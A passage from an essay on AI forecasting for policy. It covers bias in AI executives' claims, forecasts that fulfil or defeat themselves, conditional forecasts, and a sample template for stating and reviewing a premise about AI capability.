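This makes Amodei's word weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that he is wrong. If the head of an AI company had a 0.9 probability of calling AI enormously powerful when it is and 0.8 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1. A statement is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), but its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the new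 measures. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently weren't alarmed by the cost.

Commercial interests also bias forecasts downward, because a company that wants to avoid regulation has a strong incentive to describe AI as normal technology. Governments can reduce both biases by getting their premises from people with no commercial interest in AI. Burnham consulted the AI Security Institute but also relied on what the companies told him.

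A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". In a passage Lawfare quotes, the company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. If three companies all reason this way, each is right that the other two will go ahead, so each goes ahead, and together they make the premise true. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too.

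A forecast that comes true in this way is still accurate, and an outside observer can reasonably rely on it. But the companies, and governments with the power to restrain them, can't treat it as a fact independent of their own decisions. They would do better with conditional forecasts, which show how the probability depends on what they decide, as a single figure does not. For example, a credence of 50% in human-level AI by 2035 might combine 60% if companies keep racing with 20% if governments make them slow down.

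A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If companies and governments take Amodei's warning seriously, the swarm he fears may never appear, and people will then say he exaggerated. Planners should therefore not judge a premise only by whether the disaster happens.

### What a well-kept premise looks like

A planner can guard against most of these problems by writing down the premise, its purpose, the credence behind it, a date for reviewing it, and the signs that would lead to its withdrawal. For example, a security agency might write:

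- **Premise:** by the end of 2028, AI systems will be able to do a month of a skilled programmer's work without help.
- **Purpose:** deciding how much to spend on cyber defence, and nothing else.
- **Credence:** 60%.
- **Review:** every November.
- **Sign for withdrawal:** a METR time horizon below 90 hours in November 2027.

The last line is based on past trends. From 27 hours in November 2026, a year of doubling every 3.6 months would bring the time horizon to about 270 hours, and a year of doubling every seven months, the older trend, would bring it to about 90. A figure below 90 would mean that progress had fallen below even the older, slower trend. Better cyber defences wouldn't affect the time horizon, so the agency couldn't make its premise look false by preparing well.

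Shah and colleagues come closest to meeting these standards. They state their premises, look ahead to 2030 and name what would refute the most important one, although they don't say how slow progress would have to be to count as hitting a wall. Amodei's worry about a swarm has a date, September 2027, when the twelve months end. He also promises to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would lead the company to do so. Burnham's premise has neither a date nor a sign that would show it was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise needs both. A suitable sign might be hospitals or banks handing dangerous decisions over to AI within two or three years, which should not happen if they are right about how slowly institutions adapt.
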